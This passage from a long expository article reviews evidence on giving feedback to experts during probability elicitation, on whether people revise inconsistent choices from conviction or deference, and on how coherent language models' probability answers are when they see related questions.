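- **Density:** name the most likely share, then name shares that are half as likely as that one.
- **Equivalent sample:** say how many customers' records your knowledge is worth, and how many of those customers paid late.
- **Hypothetical future sample:** say how your estimate would change if you checked some more customers and found that a certain number had paid late.

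A perfectly coherent person's answers would all fit a single distribution, but Winkler found that the distribution depended on the technique used to elicit it as well as on the person.

Some arithmetic shows how such a discrepancy can arise. Suppose the prior is a beta distribution, which belongs to a standard family of curves for proportions. If the initial estimate is p and the person's knowledge is worth n observations, then finding k late payers in a new sample of N customers should change the estimate to

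(n × p + k) / (n + N)

A person might estimate that 35% of customers pay late and judge their own knowledge to be worth a sample of 30 customers. If 12 out of 20 more customers turned out to have paid late, the estimate should rise to (10.5 + 12) / 50, or 45%. But the person might say that it would rise only to 40%. That answer implies that their knowledge is worth a sample of 80 customers, not 30, and that the standard deviation of their prior is about 5 percentage points instead of 9.

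Psychologists in the 1960s found that people often change their probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem requires, which they called conservatism. Imran and colleagues found the same fault in language models that had only been pre-trained. Conservatism would make a person's answers about hypothetical samples imply too narrow a prior. But this person may also have underestimated their knowledge when they said it was worth 30 customers. As with the factory forecasts, the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong, so an analyst has good reason to ask.

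More recent experiments confirm that the form of a question affects the answer. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan describes asking people on a training course to divide their probability among ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single range for "less than 60" gave it 0.077 on average, while those who saw that range split in two gave the parts a total of 0.104. The sample was small, but the result fits a known tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories the questioner offers.

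Some early methods had experts correct conflicting answers during the questioning. Hahn's *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* describes one that used predictions about data. When an answer conflicted with earlier ones, the expert was told about the conflict and gave the judgment again. Statisticians now commonly treat feedback as the last of four stages of elicitation, after preparing the expert, collecting judgments and fitting a distribution to them.

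### What analysts show to experts

In the most common form of feedback, an expert states a few points of a distribution and an analyst fits a curve that passes through or near them. According to *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008), the expert then sees what the curve implies and may revise the original judgments or add new ones. For example, the analyst might show the curve's tertiles, the two values that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts. An expert who thinks the middle part is much more likely than the other two has a reason to revise or add judgments. The analyst can also report exceedance odds, such as the odds that a building costs more than $60 million.

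Another form of feedback expresses an expert's certainty as a number of cases. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does this for doctors who gave ranges, such as 30–40%, for how often patients show some feature of a disease. It assumes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that the true frequency is about twice as likely to lie inside the range as outside it. With a beta distribution, a range of 30–40% is then equivalent to about 84 imaginary patients, of whom about 29 have the feature, while a range of 20–50% is equivalent to fewer than ten patients.

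An analyst can show the doctor this number. A doctor who gave the narrower range after treating 15 such patients may have claimed too much certainty, unless they have also read studies of many others. The analyst can also describe hypothetical data. If 12 of the next 20 patients had the feature, the doctor's estimate would rise only from 35% to about 40%. A doctor who would raise their estimate by more than that should probably have given a wider range.

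Predictions of this kind may be easier to judge than the curve itself. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) recommend asking medical experts about things they could observe, such as the proportion of patients who recover, and avoiding odds ratios and variances. They admit they lack empirical evidence for this advice. The same reasoning would favour giving experts feedback about patients rather than about the parameters of a distribution.

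### A session under the Sheffield protocol

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a widely used package of forms, slides and software that guides an expert through a fixed series of judgments. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on eliciting priors for clinical trials and found that over half used some version of SHELF. A web-based tool called MATCH offers similar methods and draws the fitted curve.

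In an invented example, a facilitator uses SHELF to ask one expert what the planned factory will cost. The expert first gives a plausible range of $20 million to $90 million, meaning that a true cost outside it would be very surprising. The facilitator tests the range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the factory cost $91 million. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Starting with extremes is meant to counter overconfidence, because people who start with a single best estimate tend to stay too close to it.

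The expert next puts the median at $40 million, then divides each half into two equally likely parts, giving a lower quartile of $33 million and an upper quartile of $48 million. The facilitator has not suggested any costs so far. O'Hagan explains that SHELF avoids doing so at this stage because a suggested number can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

The software then fits a curve to the expert's three judgments. The fit is usually imperfect because a standard curve has only two adjustable parameters, but here a lognormal curve comes very close to all three. The facilitator reports that the curve gives a 7% chance of a cost above $60 million. The expert remembers that about one in ten comparable factories overran by that much, decides that 7% is too low, and raises the upper quartile to $51 million.

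| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated lower quartile | $33 million | $33 million |
| Stated median | $40 million | $40 million |
| Stated upper quartile | $48 million | $51 million |
| Upper quartile of the fitted curve | $48.1 million | $50.4 million |
| Implied chance of a cost above $60 million | 7% | 11% |
| Implied chance of a cost above $80 million | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The expert had a reason for this revision that didn't come from the facilitator. But the change nearly tripled the chance of a cost above $80 million, which nobody had discussed, so the facilitator should report that number too. The implied number again depends on the curve. A normal curve fits the original judgments almost as well but gives 4% instead of 7%. The expert could have kept all three judgments and asked for a curve with a longer upper tail.

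Experts in real sessions do sometimes reject a curve. O'Hagan describes a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They discussed their individual judgments, then agreed on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The software first fitted a symmetrical curve, which the experts rejected because their judgments were skewed. It then fitted a lognormal curve that started at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve implied no chance of a fall of more than 2%. The experts accepted that this might be strictly unrealistic, but kept the curve because they thought such a fall could be ignored.

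Other users of the protocol give experts less say. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two kinds of elbow surgery, the facilitator showed each expert a fitted curve in a one-to-one session but didn't comment on it or invite a revision at that stage. The European Food Safety Authority's 2019 *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, about a bacterium that kills plants, used the Sheffield protocol with a working group. The group agreed on quartiles, the analysts fitted a smooth curve and calculated more percentiles from it, and the experts reviewed and approved the result. Their approval doesn't show how closely they examined the extra percentiles.

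### Feedback about outcomes and about other experts

The word "feedback" also covers two practices that give an expert new information about the world. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can find out the next day whether it rained. Over many forecasts, this can improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) calls feedback crucial for calibrating experts, but adds that it should concern the particular kind of event they are judging and that the relevant conditions should recur as often as possible. Experts have little chance to learn this way about one-time events, such as the opening of a factory.

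Some analysts avoid the wait by asking experts about quantities whose values the analyst already knows. In the Cooke protocol, an alternative to SHELF, experts answer several of these "seed" questions. The analyst then combines everyone's distributions, giving more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions. These questions test how well the experts' probabilities match reality, not whether the probabilities are coherent.

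Other experts' answers are also evidence, because a colleague may know something the expert doesn't. In the Delphi method, experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* compares mathematical formulas for combining experts' distributions with methods that use feedback or group discussion. An expert who moves towards the group may be learning from the others or giving in to them, and neither has much to do with coherence.

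Implication feedback can show experts that their judgments don't fit together, or remind them of something relevant, as the 7% figure did in the factory session. It doesn't give them other experts' judgments, as Delphi does, or known outcomes, so results on Delphi or on training with known outcomes can't establish whether it works.

### Evidence that the practice helps

Guidelines support feedback more clearly than experiments do. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a supplement to Bojke and colleagues' project, compares 16 guidelines on structured expert elicitation (SEE) published between 1990 and 2018. Ten recommend giving experts some opportunity to revise their judgments. Five recommend graphical feedback and three others make it optional, but only two recommend showing the fitted distribution. The guidelines also disagree about what else to show. For example, one recommends reporting experts'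 scores on questions with known answers, and two recommend showing the results when the expert's numbers are used in the model they were elicited for.

Bojke and colleagues also recommend giving experts feedback and a chance to revise. But they found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices an analyst has to make. Their recommendation therefore rests mainly on existing practice and on the reasonable idea that an expert is best placed to notice when a distribution misrepresents what they think.

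Elicitation protocols are hard to compare because people use them to estimate quantities whose true values may not be known for years. O'Hagan points out that a proper comparison would need many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols, and enough quantities whose values later became known. Much of the psychological evidence comes instead from students judging single probabilities.

Bojke and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what their participants knew. *Design of the experiments* describes a game planned for 64 medical, nursing and midwifery students, who play doctors in an imaginary clinic. Each day they choose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients and see how many recover. Afterwards they state a distribution for the proportion of all patients who would recover on the better pill. Because the researchers generate the patients, they can calculate the distribution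 that a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same observations and measure how far each student's answer falls from it, separating errors in the average from errors in the amount of uncertainty. The students earn more for accurate answers.

In one experiment, some students stated a distribution by dividing the possibilities into equally likely parts, as in the factory session, and others did so by placing counters in a row of bins. The two methods represented uncertainty about equally well. Another experiment showed students a summary of a hypothetical group's answers and let them revise their own. Bojke and colleagues found no evidence that those who revised differed in accuracy from those who didn't. This casts some doubt on the Delphi method, but the students chose whether to revise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising.

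None of these experiments compared people who saw the implications of their own judgments with people who didn't. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily with the clinic game. All the students would state a median and quartiles. Some, chosen at random, would then see the tail probability their answers implied, while the rest reconsidered their answers for the same length of time, to show how much people improve just by thinking again.

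Once an expert accepts a fitted curve, all the probabilities the analyst reads from it are coherent with one another because they come from a single distribution. This is true even if the expert barely glanced at the curve, so the effect on coherence is easy to overestimate. Fitting a curve therefore resembles repair, except that the analyst asks the expert to approve the result. To find out whether the expert's own judgments had become more coherent, the analyst would have to hide the curve and ask new questions.

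### Do experts endorse any smooth curve?

Approval means little if experts would approve almost any reasonable-looking curve. The most direct evidence on whether they would comes from Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. They invited 27 cancer and urology specialists to help with an economic analysis of prostate cancer treatments. Seven took part, and six finished. In interviews averaging 28 minutes, each specialist answered two questions about treatment complications, using two methods for each. In one, they placed crosses on a chart, and in the other, they gave the lowest, highest and most likely values and then assigned probabilities to four intervals between the extremes.

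After each answer, the specialists saw a histogram of their judgments and could adjust them. The software then fitted a smooth beta curve, and the interviewer asked whether it accurately represented their belief. All six specialists approved all four of their curves without asking for further changes.

The two methods produced different answers, however. For the question that mattered to the economic analysis, the average of the specialists' combined distribution was 0.10 with the crosses and 0.14 with the intervals. The averages would have matched if every specialist had given the same distribution both times, so at least one seems to have approved two different curves for the same quantity within about half an hour.

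There are more charitable explanations. The specialists had already had a chance to correct the histogram, so the smooth curve may have had few errors left. The two curves could also have been close enough that an expert with only a vague opinion could honestly accept both. The specialists also didn't accept everything put to them. One disliked a wide distribution and called it "a smudge", and the one who failed to finish complained that 20 crosses weren't enough. Grigore and colleagues had no group that skipped the feedback, and they didn't test whether anyone would reject a deliberately wrong curve, so we can't tell from their study how much the approvals mean.

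Research on anchoring gives some reason to distrust them. Over four years, O'Hagan asked people on ten training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. The order of the questions was random, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those who considered 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions. This pattern held in every course, apart from one reversal in one of them. Merely mentioning a number in a question moved people's judgments. A facilitator who tells people that a curve implies a 7% chance also gives them a number, and it has the apparent authority of a calculation.

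Experts may also find it hard to judge whether an implied tail probability is right. O'Hagan asked a group to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a journey time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average was about 90 minutes for both. If people treat a 5% risk and a much smaller one alike, they will probably accept either when a curve implies it. O'Hagan cautions that this was a single small sample.

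The shape of the curve can't settle the matter either, because curves that look alike in the middle can differ enormously in the tails. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* plots three curves that could all fit one expert's five judgments, allowing for some imprecision in them. One is a normal curve and another is a Cauchy curve, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Suppose an expert gives a median cost of $40 million and quartiles of $32.5 million and $47.5 million. Both kinds of curve can match these judgments exactly, but the chance of a cost above $80 million is about 1 in 6,200 with the normal curve and 1 in 17 with the Cauchy. An expert who approves the general shape of either one may have no view about costs above $80 million. The paper also warns that feedback can't remove the imprecision in an expert's original judgments.

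Experts can contribute to the problem themselves. O'Hagan warns that when they place counters in bins, they may be tempted to arrange them in a nice shape instead of thinking about the probabilities. A smooth curve fitted to those counters would then look right to the expert because it has a nice shape too. It is hard to tell from elicitation sessions whether people who approve or revise their judgments are convinced or merely deferring. Psychologists have tested this more directly by confronting people with choices that break accepted rules of decision-making.

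A facilitator can reduce the risk by asking for more judgments than the curve needs before showing any curve. In this setting, statisticians call this overfitting. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, discuss it together with feedback, and *Review of SEE guidelines* lists it among ways to check coherence. In the factory session, the facilitator could have asked for the chance of a cost above $60 million before fitting anything. If the expert had answered 10%, the 7% from the curve would have conflicted with the expert's earlier answer. The expert could still have deferred to the software, but the facilitator would have had a record of what the expert thought before seeing the curve.

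## Do people revise from conviction or from deference?

People who learn that their choices break a principle of rational choice often revise them, and some of these revisions look like real corrections. In one experiment, people changed their choices to fit sensible principles about twice as often as to fit absurd ones. But they did sometimes follow the absurd ones, and in other experiments people accepted and defended false reports of their own choices. A revision is therefore weak evidence of conviction unless the experimenter also knows how often people would revise for no good reason.

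Most of this evidence concerns choices between gambles, not stated probabilities. Economists and psychologists designed these experiments to find out whether people who break a principle have made a mistake or disagree with it.

### Allais's choices and Savage's correction

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1952. It consists of two choices between lotteries, with prizes that Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives in millions of French francs. The lotteries are easier to compare if each prize depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

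| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, option B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, option C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, option D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A guarantees a fortune, and D over C because a 10% chance of 500 million seems better than an 11% chance of 100 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under the independence principle, what two options have in common should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who follows it and chooses A must also choose C.

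The same conflict appears in expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It gives each prize a number u for how much the person values it, and recommends the option with the highest average u, weighted by probability. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

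Preferring D to C leads, by a similar subtraction, to the same inequality with the sign reversed. No values of u can satisfy both.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was building a theory of rational choice on a closely related principle, chose A and D himself when Allais put the problem to him. He later set out the options by ticket number, as in the table, and decided he preferred C to D. In his 1954 book he wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices could be rational, and Mongin argues that he meant the example to show this, not to catch people making mistakes. A very prudent person might reasonably refuse to risk a guaranteed fortune, yet accept a slightly lower chance of winning when they will probably win nothing anyway.

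Like the forecaster whose answers about the factory clashed, Savage had another way to remove the conflict. He could have switched from A to B. He could also have kept A and D by rejecting independence, as many thoughtful people do. It is much harder for the forecaster to defend giving an event and its complement probabilities that sum to 0.90. People who leave a conflict standing in these experiments may therefore have good reasons, as may an expert who rejects a number that depends on the analyst's choice of curve.

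### Arguments on both sides

To find out whether other people would follow Savage, Kenneth MacCrimmon explained the principle to business executives in 1968. The executives first made their choices, then read arguments for and against several principles and discussed them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives.

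In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with written arguments. In their first experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices like Allais's and then read an argument against their choices. Those who had broken the independence principle read a case for Savage's view, and those who had followed it read a case for Allais's. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

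In their second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated Allais's as more compelling, yet most of them then chose as Savage would have. This is puzzling, as Benjamin and colleagues remark. It also suggests that we can't reliably explain people's choices by asking which argument convinced them.

Slovic and Tversky's first result has held up in larger experiments. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two recent replications in which people kept breaking the principle after reading the case for it. In one, 147 people chose for real money. Of the 60 who initially broke the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who initially followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The share of people breaking the principle was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments.

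Savage's argument led 53% of the violators to switch to complying, but one short argument also moved 38% of the remaining people in the opposite direction. If the experimenters had presented only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that most violations are mistakes. Pure deference would probably have produced similar rates in both groups, so the higher rate for Savage's argument is some evidence that people responded to its content. But the two groups also differed in their original choices, and perhaps in how firmly they held them.

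### Paying people to endorse a principle

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took a different approach. They had people commit to principles before making any choices, so that each person would later face a conflict between two decisions of their own. The main experiment involved 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six principles, which economists call axioms:

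- **Transitivity:** if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose A from a set of three, still choose it when one of the others is removed.
- **Dominance:** choose a lottery that gives a better chance of reaching every prize level.
- **Independence:** if you choose A over B, still choose A when both are mixed in the same way with a third lottery.
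- **Branch independence:** don't change your choice when a prize common to both lotteries changes.
- **Consistency:** make the same choice when you see the same pair again.

The experimenters explained each rule with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. Subjects decided whether to adopt the rule or make the relevant choice themselves, and the experimenters paid each subject for one decision picked at random. If that decision was to adopt transitivity, for example, the subject chose between A and B and between B and C, and the experimenters applied the rule to the choice between A and C. Adopting a rule could therefore leave subjects with a lottery they didn't want, so they had a reason to adopt only rules they agreed with.

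Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom to test whether subjects would adopt any rule they were shown. For example, the opposite of transitivity requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose C over A. Subjects adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. Subjects also saw six meaningless rules, which made the pairing of axioms and opposites harder to notice.

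Subjects then answered 33 lottery problems, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the axioms on them. Agreeing with an axiom in the abstract evidently didn't help subjects follow it. Those who had adopted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, subjects saw, for each conflict, the rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it, with a short, neutral explanation of what the rule would have required. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and the revised decisions also counted for payment. The table shows what they did, along with the results of a later online experiment with 500 people that tested only independence.

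| Rule (number of conflicts) | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory (29) | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
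| Its opposite, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised once they saw them. The 20% for the opposite rules makes that less certain, because it suggests that some people change their choices to fit any rule they have adopted. The people who adopted an opposite rule may have been unusually careless or compliant, but the gap remains among those who adopted both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and the opposite in 19%, so nearly half of their revisions towards the axioms might have occurred even if the rule had made no sense.

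In the online experiment, when people's choices conflicted with a rule, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence (the principle that divided Allais and Savage) or its opposite. Without the opposite rule for comparison, that 31% would have looked like evidence that people regard breaking independence as a mistake.

Participants in the online experiment also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their choices first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule. These results would make sense if giving way to a rule takes less thought than rejecting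 it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that quick answers can also indicate strong preferences, and that the correlations are hard to interpret.

Some people may revise because they were unsure of their original answer, rather than from conviction or deference. One participant switched every choice that conflicted with the rule, and wrote that these were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Someone who barely prefers one lottery to another can reasonably let a rule decide. Similarly, an expert who is torn between 10% and 15% may be happy to accept whichever number is consistent with their other answers.

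People may also leave a conflict unresolved because they are tired. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

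### Which principles do people correct themselves on?

Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall figure combines very different results for the six axioms. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency and 78% of conflicts with irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29% of conflicts with dominance. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, without giving more weight to people who had more conflicts. They found that subjects revised significantly more for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

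Bayle and colleagues suggest that people can't easily see why a choice breaks a complicated rule, even with an explanation on the screen. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, whereas the two axioms that passed did not. Consistency doesn't fit this account, since it is the simplest rule and failed the test. But so few subjects adopted its opposite that there were only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison. For some axioms, then, the reanalysis shows a lack of evidence more than it shows that people reject the principle.

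Bayle and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. People again revised more for the axiom than for its opposite, but they revised far less overall than the original laboratory subjects. On average, they changed 21% of their conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 7% to fit its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the laboratory. The online participants also adopted the opposite rule 51% of the time, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many of them may have misunderstood the rules or paid little attention. The size of the effect depends heavily on who takes part and how, even for one of the two best-supported principles.

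### When people can see a reason to disagree

A short, tidy rule may seem correct partly because the screen shows no reason to break it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the experiment with this in mind. It left out the opposite rules, which could have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. It also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each one would pay for the same random number.

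One of their problems shows why this matters:

| | Numbers 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the dominance axiom. But someone who chooses it and draws number 90 gets nothing and sees that lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting the choice has a reason to choose lottery 2.

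Herweg and colleagues tested four of the axioms on 237 people in Bonn. Everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no axiom, and saw all the choices relevant to an axiom together. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the axiom, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting and still breaking it. A quarter of the 948 combinations of person and axiom were classified as mistakes or intentional violations, and about 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other combinations, the person had never broken the axiom.

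Much of the apparent contradiction with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom (from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 73% to 43% for transitivity). People who have already accepted a principle are understandably more willing to correct choices that violate it.

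The intentional share may also be too high, because someone who never endorsed an axiom, broke it, and then clicked through the review without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues answer that people changed their minds about the axiom itself in 29% of the intentional cases, which takes some effort. In the other 71% they didn't, and some of those people may have been tired or uninterested rather than convinced. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design has a similar problem, because people who merely gave in can appear to have corrected a mistake.

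### Pressure to please the experimenter

In psychology, experimenter demand is the pressure participants feel to do what they think the experimenter wants. It is the closest human counterpart to sycophancy in language models. Any experimenter who points out a conflict creates some of this pressure, since participants may assume they ought to fix the conflict.

Slovic and Tversky tried to balance the pressure on participants by giving them arguments for both sides. Benjamin and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether two arguments are equally persuasive. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, the principle comes from the participant's own earlier decision, which should weaken the experimenter's authority, and the opposite rules measure how much people comply regardless of content. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because stating a rule clearly is in effect arguing for it,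 and an absurd opposite gives nobody a good reason to reject the original.

Herweg and colleagues' displays may instead have pushed people towards breaking dominance. About half of the participants broke it at least once when they could compare the lotteries number by number, but nobody did in a further group of 112 people who saw only a plain list of each lottery's prizes and probabilities. The fuller displays may have revealed a real reason to choose the worse lottery, or they may just have made it harder to see which was worse.

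Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same decision in several forms. They then showed students pairs of their own answers and, without stating any principle, asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both or different ones. Students could change either answer, both or neither. About half of the pairs already agreed, so the researchers used these as a placebo to measure how often people change answers just because somebody invites them to.

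The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted and 1.9% of those that already agreed. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. But they became no more consistent on one principle, which says that outcomes no longer possible should not affect a choice. Students who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have fixed their conflicts on that principle too.

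The students' revised choices also agreed more across the two sessions than their first answers had. The researchers' questions encouraged consistency within a session but didn't favour any particular investment, so this agreement suggests that students were moving towards preferences of their own. But Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording wasn't entirely neutral. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers recommend using "and" instead in future.

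The 1.9% also doesn't measure obedience very well. Students whose two answers already agreed had no reason to think that the researchers wanted a change. To measure obedience, the researchers would have had to tell students that their answers conflicted when they didn't. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a similar test for future experiments, which would give the same label to options that really differ, so that sensible answers look inconsistent. They also suggest asking people whether they would like to change a revised answer back.

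### Defending choices they never made

Experiments on choice blindness show how readily people accept false information about themselves. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

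Hall and Johansson later ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. Participants filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of some of the statements. When participants discussed their answers with the experimenter, most accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it.

These people may have been trusting the written record of their answers rather than trying to please anyone. That is usually sensible, since such records are almost always right. But the results undermine one obvious test of conviction, which is asking people why they revised. Someone who can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made can presumably also give them for a revision they made out of deference.

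Choice blindness differs somewhat from accepting a false implication. Someone given a false report of an earlier choice can check it only against memory, while an expert told that two probabilities imply a third can redo the calculation. Experts might therefore catch false implications more often than Johansson and Hall's participants caught swapped photographs. But they might catch them less often if the calculation is hard and comes from a statistician's software.

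### What a fair test would compare

An experimenter could test whether people revise from conviction or deference by telling some of them a true implication of their answers and others a false one. Suppose 200 experts all give the factory a 0.30 chance of opening, a 0.80 chance of employing over 1,000 people if it opens, and a 0.15 chance of both. The experimenter tells half of them, correctly, that their first two answers imply 0.24 for both, and tells the other half, in the same words, that those answers imply 0.06. Both numbers are 0.09 away from the experts' 0.15, so both groups would have to change their answer by the same amount to match.

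If 60 of the first hundred experts move to 0.24, we learn little about why until we compare them with the second hundred. If 50 of the second hundred move to 0.06, most of the experts were probably accepting whatever number they heard. If only five do, most of those who moved to 0.24 had probably checked the calculation or already sensed that 0.15 was too low.

None of the experiments on rational choice made this exact comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck came closest with their opposite rules, which were absurd, but the conflicts they reported were all real. Experimental economists generally avoid deceiving participants, which may be one reason nobody has tried it. Even a large gap between the two groups wouldn't show why the experts changed that answer rather than one of the other two.

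## Does a model become more coherent when it sees its own related answers?

Language models give more coherent probabilities when they answer related questions together, and one model became almost perfectly coherent when it answered fourteen of them in a single query. But a model that answers everything at once has no earlier answer to revise, so this doesn't show how it would respond to being shown what its earlier answers imply. Searches of research preprints found no experiment that gave a model the complements, conditionals or exceedance odds that followed from its own answers and invited it to revise them.

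The available evidence is therefore indirect. In some experiments, researchers varied how many related questions a model saw at once. In others, they showed the model its earlier answers without pointing out any conflict.

### The closest attempts at a direct test

The closest experiment is a small one in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* by Imel and Qi (2026), who used language models to simulate people discussing whether a claim is true. Some of their prompts reminded the model that the probabilities of two complementary statements sum to 1 and told it to apply that rule. They tested three open-weight models with only three or four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

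The reminder made Gemma more consistent. It didn't change Llama's consistency when the prompt contained evidence that settled the claim. When the prompt contained no evidence, the reminder made Qwen less consistent, and its paired answers missed a sum of 1 by about 0.1 more on average.

This falls short of implication feedback because the model saw one claim at a time, with the rule but without its own answer about the opposite claim. Suppose a forecaster is told that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must sum to 1, but not that it earlier gave the factory a 30% chance of opening. It can't work out from the rule alone that it should now give a 70% chance that the factory won't open.

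Two other projects come close to this procedure. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observed in 2025 that a bettor can exploit incoherent models with Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar cite them for proposing repairs, but a repair can be a calculation that is never shown to the model. Andrews also notes that a forecasting system described by Alur and colleagues in 2025 uses a supervising model to reconcile different forecasts. The supervising model receives conflicting forecasts of one event, rather than the implications of answers about several events.

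A model also has to notice a contradiction before it can resolve it for good reasons. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested this by giving each model 380 sets of contradictory statements about how fictional places were related. Each model had to either infer the relation between two places or point out that the statements conflicted. GPT-4o caught 15% of the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 58%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 99%. Every set was contradictory, so a model that always reported a conflict would have scored 100%.

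Even so, current reasoning models can probably detect that 0.30 and 0.60 don't sum to 1 when shown both numbers. It is less clear what they would do next, because the experimenters supplied the contradictions in this test and the models had no answers of their own to defend or give up.

### Betting against fifteen models

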